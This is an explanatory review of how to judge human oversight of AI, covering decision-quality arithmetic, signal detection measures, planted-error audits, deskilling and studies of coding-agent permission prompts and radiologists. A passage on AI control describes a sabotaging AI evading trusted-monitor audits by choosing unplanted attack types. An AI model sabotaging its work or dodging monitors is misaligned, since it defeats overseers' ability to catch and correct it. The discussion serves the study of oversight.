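# Judging human oversight of AI: the quality of decisions and the effects on overseers' skill and judgement

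## What is human oversight of AI, and what could make it good?

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, monitors, checks, approves, corrects or stops an AI system's work while the system is in use. Hospitals, government offices and software companies use overseers because AI systems make mistakes that testing before release does not reveal. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, now require oversight for high-risk uses. An overseer may catch the AI system's mistakes, let them through or add new ones, and months of this work may also change the overseer's own skill and judgement.

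### Three overseers at work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its account of oversight with a radiologist who reads a head CT scan that software has already analysed. The software has highlighted regions that may be bleeding and given a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist studies the scan, agrees or disagrees with the software, and writes the report. If both miss a bleed, treatment comes late, and if both wrongly identify one, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. This is a fairly favourable case for oversight because the radiologist can look at the same evidence as the software.

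Caseworkers at the British Home Office use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out immigration records and recommends what action staff should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. IPIC applies written rules rather than learning from data, so some people would not call it AI, but the caseworker's position would be much the same with a more modern system. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. It also said that an accepted recommendation takes effect only once someone enters it in the main casework system, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Privacy International, the campaign group that obtained the training materials, is more critical. Its *Automating the hostile environment*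 points out that officials must explain a rejection but need not explain an acceptance. This gives caseworkers with a backlog a reason to agree, though it does not show how often they accept recommendations for that reason. Accepting a wrong recommendation can harm the person whose case is being decided. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traces how a benefits caseworker's approval of one wrong recommendation, from a decision-support tool called Avola, can leave an eligible person without benefits.

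The third overseer is a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and takes actions such as running commands or opening files. The agent asks for permission before some of these actions. Reading the finished code is not enough, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

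Those are self-reports, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has records of behaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem, since most commands are probably safe, so the company also tested whether overseers would notice a planted error. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

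### Advising, approving, monitoring, stopping

One way to tell the types of oversight apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. When the AI advises, as it does the radiologist, there is no decision until the person makes one. When the person approves, the AI proposes a specific action, which doesn't go ahead until the person agrees. When the person monitors, the system carries on unless they step in. The bluntest way to step in is to stop an action or the whole system. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg sets out a similar range in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. She adds a further type, in which a person examines the AI's output after someone has contested it.

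A common shorthand describes the human as "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring and handling exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall results). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs between them. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

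In practice, jobs shift between these types of oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, which moves many programmers from approving to monitoring. Many were already monitoring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. An earlier Anthropic study, as reported by The Decoder, found that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. The type of oversight matters because it determines what the overseer can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. A good record at one kind of oversight is therefore weak evidence of performance at another.

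Overseers also differ in whether oversight is their whole job. One of the Dagstuhl working groups considered a remote operator who looks after a fleet of driverless vehicles and responds when a vehicle reports a situation it cannot handle. That operator only supervises, whereas the radiologist and the programmer use AI in their own work and must also check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this double role is demanding because the user must judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe while trying to get something done. However, a user still does part of the underlying work and gets some practice from it, which a pure supervisor may not. Much of the evidence on oversight comes from people who use AI advice, and it may not fully apply to people who only supervise.

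Oversight may also involve more than checking single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one report is doing real-time oversight, and one who also tells the developers about a pattern of errors is contributing to systemic oversight.

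### Two standards

The first standard for good oversight is decision quality, meaning how often the final decisions made under oversight are right and how serious the errors are. The second is the effects on overseers, meaning whether the work improves or harms their skill, attention and judgement. Retained skill is usually measured by unaided performance, which is how well a person does the underlying task with the AI switched off.

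One group of overseers can make better decisions with AI than another group, yet be less skilled without it. In an invented example, two hospitals, Northside and Southside, use the same diagnostic tool. Last year, the doctors at both reached the right diagnosis in 94% of cases with the tool and 88% without it. This year, Northside's doctors are right in 95% of cases with the tool but only 80% without it, while Southside's are right in 93% with it and still right in 88% without it.

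Arithmetic can settle some of the disagreement. If the tool is unavailable for one fifth of cases, both hospitals are right 92% of the time overall. If it is unavailable less often than that, Northside is right more often. Few hospitals lose their software for a fifth of cases, so Northside looks ahead. But this calculation assumes that the 95% accuracy will last. If the tool starts to fail on a new group of patients, doctors who can no longer diagnose well alone are probably less likely to notice. The calculation also counts skill only as a backup for the tool. Accuracy figures cannot settle the ethical question of whether something has gone wrong when doctors lose skill but no patient ever suffers for it.

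Researchers' definitions lean towards the first standard. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that somebody has to assign, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways of achieving this, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and keeps right ones well enough that human and machine together do better than either could alone.

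The Dagstuhl report adds four conditions on the overseer: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A radiologist who cannot see the scan lacks epistemic access, and one whose corrections never reach the patient's record lacks causal power. One who is too exhausted to concentrate lacks self-control, and one who only wants to clear the queue has the wrong intentions.

Both groups of researchers judge oversight by the harm it avoids and treat the overseer's skill as a means to that end, so Northside's doctors could get a good deal worse before its oversight counted as failing. Neither group overlooks this problem. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, and Langer and colleagues report measures of overseers' knowledge, motivation, mental load and long-term performance.

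### What the work can do to overseers

Automation bias means following a machine's output when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app past a "road closed" sign, or a writer might overlook a misspelt word because the spellchecker did not mark it.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Trusting a pocket calculator isn't complacent, because calculators rarely fail. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. Unlike automation bias, complacency concerns effort rather than outcome. A complacent programmer may go a year without approving anything harmful if the agent never proposes anything harmful.

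Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the feel for what a draft has strategically left out. If a trainee joined the same firm and never drafted a contract alone, they would fail to acquire the skill in the first place, which some writers call "never-skilling". This is easier to miss because the trainee had no skill to lose, so a test before and after would show no decline.

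Overseers' judgement can also change while their attention and skill stay the same. A teacher who marks essays alongside an AI's suggested grades may, after a year or so, come to value the qualities that the AI grades highly. The teacher's idea of a good essay has then changed, but it is hard to call that change an error where there is no agreed right answer.

Some of these effects are temporary. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A decline that fast looks like inattention, and a break might well reverse it, although the experiment did not test that. Lost skill is more lasting, and rest does not restore it. Complacency can be a temporary lapse at the end of a long shift or a settled habit. An employer can therefore deal with inattention by shortening shifts, but restoring a skill takes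 practice or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence is about people who used AI for their own writing or programming, so that evidence supports the claim about dedicated supervisors only indirectly.

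### Why is a human there at all?

How much each standard should count may depend on why an organisation wants a person in the process. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that nobody can assess whether a human improves a system without knowing what the human is supposed to do, and that policymakers seldom specify this. Their paper lists nine possible roles, and one person often fills several.

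The most familiar purpose of human oversight is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers appear to have helped a great deal while still letting through far too many false accusations. Overseers can also catch outputs that are right for most people but wrong for the person concerned, such as a surgical risk score that assumes blood transfusions for a patient whose religion forbids them.

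Resilience means that someone can take over, or shut the system down, when it breaks. How well people perform without the system therefore matters directly. A pilot who can no longer fly without the autopilot does not provide resilience, even if the last thousand flights went smoothly.

Organisations also want someone to bear responsibility. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate when the overseer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the overseer only takes the blame. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain lost track of which station was steering, and the ship collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The navigation system displayed that information in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but Crootof and colleagues knew of no consequences for anyone who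 had developed or deployed the system.

A fourth purpose is respect for the person affected, on the view that a machine alone should not decide an important matter for anyone. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software sorts applicants into red, amber and green. The manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. If the purpose of oversight was for a person to consider each applicant, the manager has failed even if every rejection was correct.

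Having a human oversee AI can also do nothing more than reassure people. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses researcher Ben Green's harsher criticism that a nominal overseer gives an agency cover for adopting a flawed algorithm.

The remaining roles on the scholars' list include giving reasons for decisions, protecting jobs and slowing things down. Several have little to do with accuracy. For example, if a regulator required a person to approve every high-frequency trade in order to slow the market, the market would slow even if that person never rejected a trade.

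## How can decision quality and effects on overseers be measured?

An organisation that uses human oversight to catch errors can test it by comparing the decisions made under oversight with those the AI would have made alone. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Counting corrected mistakes isn't enough to show this, because overseers who corrected 40 wrong outputs may also have made 50 correct ones wrong.

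### When does an overseer improve on the AI?

Suppose each case has only two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed". The AI is right in a share p of cases. The overseer's catch rate, h, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with the right answer. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of the AI's right outputs that the overseer replaces with a wrong answer. Every case then falls into one of four groups.

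| | Overseer accepts the output | Overseer changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Right decision: p(1 − f) | Wrong decision: pf |
| AI is wrong | Wrong decision: (1 − p)(1 − h) | Right decision: (1 − p)h |

Adding the two groups of right decisions gives the overseen accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that are right:

overseen accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The AI alone would have scored p, so the overseer changes the score by (1 − p)h − pf. That is a gain only if (1 − p)h is larger than pf, which rearranges to:

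h/f > p/(1 − p)

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the same condition more simply in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, as a requirement that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. The right-hand side of the inequality is the number of right outputs the AI produces for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy it is 9, so the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 99% accuracy it is 99.

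Evaluators who measure only the share of AI errors an overseer catches cannot tell useful oversight from harmful oversight, because overseers can also change right outputs to wrong ones. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, an overseer who catches and fixes 40% of its errors corrects 40 outputs. If they also spoil 5% of the right outputs, that adds 45 errors, and the total right falls to 895, which is worse than leaving the AI alone. If they spoil only 2%, that adds 18 errors, and the total rises to 922. But if the AI gets 990 cases right, the overseer who spoils 2% also does harm, because they fix 4 errors and add about 20.

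This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, which is true in few real jobs. Suppose that one in 100 of a coding agent's commands is harmful, and that approving a harmful command does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, because the harmful command deletes a database and the refusal wastes a minute. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a wrongful override, the break-even ratio shrinks by a factor of k, in this case from 99 to about 0.1. A programmer who refuses half of the harmful commands and 30% of the harmless ones then prevents far more harm than they cause, even though they make far more mistakes than the agent. But a break-even ratio below 1 also means that refusing commands by coin toss would be better than approving them all, and refusing every command would be better still, so an agent that risky probably shouldn't have access to the database.

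When one kind of mistake is worse than another, Schoeffer and colleagues use the Fβ-score, a weighted score that can penalise following a wrong recommendation more heavily than overriding a right one. Any single score may still not show which errors the overseer catches. A pharmacist who fixes 40% of an AI's errors might be fixing misspelt names and missing wrong doses. In tasks with more than two possible answers, such as diagnosis, a doctor can replace one wrong answer with another, so the catch rate should count only correct replacements.

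Measuring decision quality also requires knowing which answers were right. Researchers know this in a laboratory, but in a workplace it may become clear only months later, or never. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do research inside AI companies, proposes that companies record, for each AI-generated output, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If defects become more common, the reviewing may have got worse, or the AI's work may need more of it. Such a record also leaves out defects that nobody has found, and it rarely captures wrongful overrides. For example, when a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the software recommended, nobody learns how that applicant would have done the job.

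### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

An overseer can catch a larger share of errors by getting better at spotting them, or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists use it to study judgements from uncertain evidence, such as whether a witness has seen a face before. According to the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, accuracy alone doesn't distinguish ability from caution.

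Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to overseers. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error for a given amount of evidence. For example, a nervous trainee and a confident consultant may find the same shadow on a scan equally suspicious, but only the trainee reports it. The theory can also cover unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness for judging which objections are correct.

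The formulas are short. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, use the standard ones. For a task with two answers they are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the overseer objects to right and wrong outputs equally often, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they object. The overseer who caught 40% of errors and spoilt 5% of right outputs has a d′ of about 1.4.

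The table below keeps that sensitivity fixed and varies only the readiness to object, again over 1,000 cases, of which the AI gets 900 right. The last column counts each wrongful override as 1 and each uncaught AI error as 10.

| Overseer's readiness | AI errors fixed | Right outputs spoilt | Right decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Objects rarely | 19 | 10 | 909 | 820 |
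| Objects sometimes | 40 | 45 | 895 | 645 |
| Objects often | 78 | 241 | 737 | 461 |
| Always objects | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

If all errors matter equally, this person does best by objecting in about 29 cases and letting 81 of the AI's errors through. If missed errors are ten times as bad as mistaken objections, they do best by objecting in about 319 cases, although they then make only 737 right decisions. So a low catch rate may reflect a sensible policy rather than difficulty spotting errors, in which case retraining the overseer would be the wrong remedy.

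Peh and colleagues give the general rule for setting the threshold. An overseer should require stronger evidence before objecting when the AI is right more often, or when a false alarm is worse compared with a miss. If the two errors are equally bad and the AI is right 90% of the time, the evidence should be at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, which is the break-even ratio again. By this rule, over-reliance means objecting too seldom for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means objecting too often.

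*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result for people who take advice from AI. A neutral attitude works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a leaning towards acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate. The meaning of "liberal" depends on the signal, which is what the person is trying to detect, and this can differ between papers. In *Beyond AI advice* the signal is correct advice, so a "liberal" judge accepts a lot of it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker treat errors as the signal, so a liberal judge in their scheme would object a lot.

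Working conditions can shift overseers' threshold without changing how well they tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how overseers interpret evidence. The Home Office makes caseworkers explain only their rejections, which could shift their threshold. The design of the tool may matter too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps the user weigh hypotheses, and warns that accuracy and agreement rates don't show whether a design has moved the user's threshold.

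These measures require a fair number of errors for the overseer to catch. If an overseer catches four errors out of four, z(100%) is infinite and so is d′. The usual correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which makes the catch rate 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Even so, four errors are very weak evidence of an overseer's ability.

### How much people rely on the AI, and how well

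Researchers often report how frequently people accept an AI's output, but this rate alone is a poor measure of decision quality. Schoeffer and colleagues, who study people taking AI advice rather than dedicated supervisors, separate the amount of reliance (how many recommendations someone follows) from its quality (whether they follow the right ones). Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven, for an acceptance rate of 70%. All ten decisions are right if the person follows the seven right recommendations, but only four are right if the person overrides three of those and follows the three wrong ones instead.

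Accuracy alone can mislead as well. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which people follow half of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and get half of their decisions right. When they see one type of explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, and their accuracy rises to 60%. When they see another type, they follow 90% of the recommendations and their accuracy also rises to 60%, even though every override is a mistake. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would call the explanations equally good. But if the AI later got worse, the accuracy of the people who follow 90% of its recommendations would probably fall too.

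How often people accept an AI's outputs limits how accurate their decisions can be. In a two-answer task with an AI that is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts fewer than 80% of its outputs cannot beat it. Only 10 outputs in every 100 are wrong, so a person who overrides 21 must have changed at least 11 right answers to wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance from 0, the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate, to 1, the best. They applied the score to an earlier experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which people followed more than 85% of the AI's recommendations. The score was 0.29 with one kind of explanation and 0.22 with another.

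In a small trial, an overseer can beat the AI by luck. With the ten recommendations above, someone who follows seven at random beats the AI 18% of the time. With 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 60% of the time, someone who follows 95 at random beats it 31% of the time. Luck can also make an overseer look harmful, so a real trial that recorded 40 catches and 45 wrongful overrides could not establish that the overseer did harm. If it recorded 40 catches and 18 wrongful overrides, the overseer's net benefit would be hard to put down to chance.

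A researcher can learn more by recording the person's answer both before and after they see the AI's output, which shows what the advice changed. However, people may stick to their first answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs people don't give an answer before seeing the AI's output.

### Testing people with the AI switched off

These figures don't show whether the work is changing the overseer. The most direct way to check for a change in skill is to measure the overseer's unaided performance before they start using the AI and again some months later.

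The cause of a change in performance can be hard to identify. In the invented example of the two hospitals, the accuracy of Northside's doctors without the tool fell from 88% to 80%. They may have lost skill, but this year's patients may have been harder to diagnose, or several senior doctors may have retired. Southside provides a comparison group. Its doctors stayed at 88%, so harder cases are a less likely explanation if both hospitals see similar patients and kept similar staff. The comparison would be stronger if doctors had been randomly assigned to use the tool heavily, because those who choose to rely on it may differ from those who don't. Using the same cases in both tests creates a different problem, because doctors may remember the answers, which could mask a real decline.

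Someone tested the day after losing a familiar tool may do badly because the routine has changed. If their score recovers after a week or two of ordinary work without it, they were probably unsettled rather than deskilled. To assess trainees who have always had the AI, researchers need a comparison group who learned without it. Earlier year groups are the easiest to find, but their teaching may have differed in other ways.

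A good unaided score also doesn't guarantee good oversight, because writing a contract is a different task from finding a flaw in someone else's. Peh and colleagues cite work by Riedl and Weidmann that separated people's ability alone from their ability with AI and found that ability with AI is a distinct trait. In Peh and colleagues' own test, candidates do a task with the AI and then answer questions about their work with the AI switched off, which checks whether they understood what they handed in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skill. An employer who scored those sessions would get a series of unaided results with little extra work.

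### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Testing people without the AI takes time, so employers may prefer to use the logs they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when the agent's actions become more complex. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes go up. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, the ICO, a British regulator, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

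Each of these trends has an innocent explanation. Experienced reviewers work faster, and someone who already knows the case has less need to ask questions. The override rate is particularly hard to interpret. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the overseer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, which comes to 58 overrides in 1,000 cases. A year later, the same overseer makes only 35.

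The AI may have improved. If it is now right 96% of the time and the overseer hasn't changed, they fix 16 of its 40 errors and spoil about 19 right outputs, which makes 35 overrides and 957 right decisions out of 1,000. The AI alone would have got 960 right, so the overseer now makes the results slightly worse. Or the AI may be no better and the overseer may have stopped looking closely. If they now catch only 17% of its errors, they fix 17 and spoil 18, which also makes 35 overrides but leaves only 899 right decisions.

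A steady override rate can be just as misleading. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% while the overseer's catch rate fell from 40% to 21%, there would still be 58 overrides. This could realistically happen, because automated aids can become less reliable without any alert. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, study operators who have to infer such a decline from scattered errors.

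Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations, because the tester knows how many there were. The overseer should still catch about 40% of them if the AI improved, but about 17% if the overseer stopped looking closely. An expert audit of a random sample of the AI's outputs provides a second check by estimating the AI's accuracy directly.

### How to plant an error

A tester can insert a known mistake into the AI's output to see whether the overseer objects, while making sure that the mistake can't do any damage if they don't. The ICO gives organisations the option of a version of this called "mystery shopping", in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their review is meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted mistake could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

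The overseer should also see outputs with nothing wrong in them. Otherwise the test measures only the catch rate, and someone who objects to everything gets full marks. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements next to the errors, and candidates lose credit if they change the true ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems, but its design would also work for people. It uses four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with only four errors each, because real papers seldom contain many. The errors range from subtle to blatant.

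It is hard to plant errors of the right difficulty. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), also a test of AI reviewers, began with errors so basic that the systems found them easily. Better ones came from deleting text as well as adding mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Peh and colleagues had a different problem, because the AI model they told to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials refused in all five attempts, sometimes with an explanation that revealed the planted error. They now let the model reply honestly and have a separate program insert the error afterwards. They choose kinds of error that other studies have found to be common in AI-written summaries, mainly unsupported additions and missing content.

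Planting one error per person can show how often a group catches errors, but not how often any one member does. Anthropic's test worked this way, with one dangerous command per tester. An employer needs many more planted errors to judge an individual. If someone catches 8 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. If they catch 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. But planting 100 errors in a short period would make errors far more common than they are in the actual job, and would probably make the overseer more alert than usual.

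The most serious limitation is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends repeating such tests to estimate how long reviewers keep their ability, but cautions that the results apply only to the classes of error planted. The paper considers AI control, a set of safety methods for AI systems that might deliberately sabotage their work. In some of these methods, a weaker, trusted AI picks out suspicious outputs for people to audit, and the designers assume that an audit will reveal any attack. Planting attacks among those outputs would test this assumption, but an AI attempting sabotage could choose a kind of attack that nobody had planted. A similar problem arises without sabotage when a new version of an AI makes subtler mistakes than the old one. Overseers may keep catching the old planted errors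 but miss the new mistakes.

### Asking overseers about themselves

Employers can also use questionnaires, which are cheap and probably the best way to find out whether overseers are bored, overloaded or afraid to object. But they are a poor way to measure skill. Peh and colleagues point out that self-report captures what people believe about their skill, not the skill itself. They cite a review of 16 questionnaires and tests of AI literacy, of which only three required people to perform a task.

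Overseers find it particularly hard to judge their own decline because they don't notice the errors they miss. Unless someone tells them later, a day when they overlooked five mistakes feels the same as a day when there were none. Even people's descriptions of their own habits can be hard to reconcile. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, some reviewers who described themselves as careful often approved actions with little scrutiny.

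Questions about trust have a similar weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A caseworker who distrusts the software may still accept nearly everything it recommends because there are 60 more cases to finish that day.

### When measuring changes the work

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to aim for it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it applies to monitoring overseers. Staff who are rewarded for long review times can leave the window open while they do something else, and staff who must make a minimum number of overrides can override something harmless. A bonus for catching planted errors might teach people how to recognise the planted errors, and it would also encourage them to object to everything if nobody counts false alarms.

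Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer who collects the data to improve oversight may later use it to judge or dismiss staff. This is a concern in itself, and it could also distort the measurements. People who expect to be punished for missing a planted test case will probably be less honest about being tired, and they may look for ways to spot the tests. An employer could reduce the risk by reporting results by team and keeping them out of individual appraisals, but that would make it harder to identify individuals who need retraining. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these concerns.

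The same measures can also affect the AI. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the AI did well and may use it in training. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers will approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and that training on those approvals will make the AI produce more output like that. The approval rate would then rise even though overseers were checking less well.

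## Do overseers catch the AI's errors?

In experiments, people who check an AI's output usually catch some of its errors. But they often miss others, and they often change so many correct outputs to wrong ones that the AI would have done better alone. They do best when they are good at the task themselves. Nearly all of the evidence comes from people who take an AI's advice while doing a task, such as doctors making a diagnosis, rather than from dedicated supervisors.

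### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Some US courts use computer-generated risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people respond to such scores. They recruited online workers to make predictions about defendants, gave them a financial incentive to report what they really expected, and showed some of them the score. They also examined whether responses to the score depended on the defendant's race, since even a fair score could produce unfair decisions if people followed it for some defendants and ignored it for others. Green and Chen concluded that courts should judge a risk score by its effect on real decisions, not only by how well it predicts.

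Researchers have since run many experiments that compare people with AI, people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a fairly large gain (g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages). However, they did worse than the better of the two working alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A hospital that reports only that its doctors improved with AI has not shown that doctors using AI do better than the AI alone.

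The results varied enormously between experiments and depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Accepting or rejecting an AI's output is a decision, so the loss of 0.27 is the more relevant figure for oversight.

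An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows how much people's own ability can matter. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in another, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers (63%).

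The AI made equally many errors in both tasks, so the number of errors can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, but it would make human oversight less reliable when the AI is more capable than the person checking it.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

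Experts can consider a good AI's predictions and still not benefit from them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave a probability for each of several conditions. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI never had access to the history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

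The AI was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their average distance from the right answer barely changed, and they took about 4% longer per case. Seeing the clinical history reduced that distance by 4.8%. The researchers took the right answer from a panel of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the history, which probably made the AI look slightly worse than it would have against a panel that had seen only the images.

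Although the AI's advice had no effect on average, it improved accuracy when the probability the AI gave was close to 0 or 1, and reduced accuracy when it was intermediate. The advice also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but did harm when they were already nearly sure, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly could not, on average, get worse by receiving more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. In simplified form, their model is:

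log odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing the AI)

The odds here are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1, and measures the strength of the AI's evidence by how much it adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so their b was below 1. This mistake alone would have wasted some of the AI's advice, but it could not have made their decisions worse, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

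The harm came from a different mistake, because the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI responds to the same shadow, and its output also favours disease by 3 to 1. If the AI has picked up nothing else, the right answer is still 75%. A radiologist who treats the output as separate evidence counts the shadow twice and multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Even one who gives the AI only half its proper weight ends up at about 84%.

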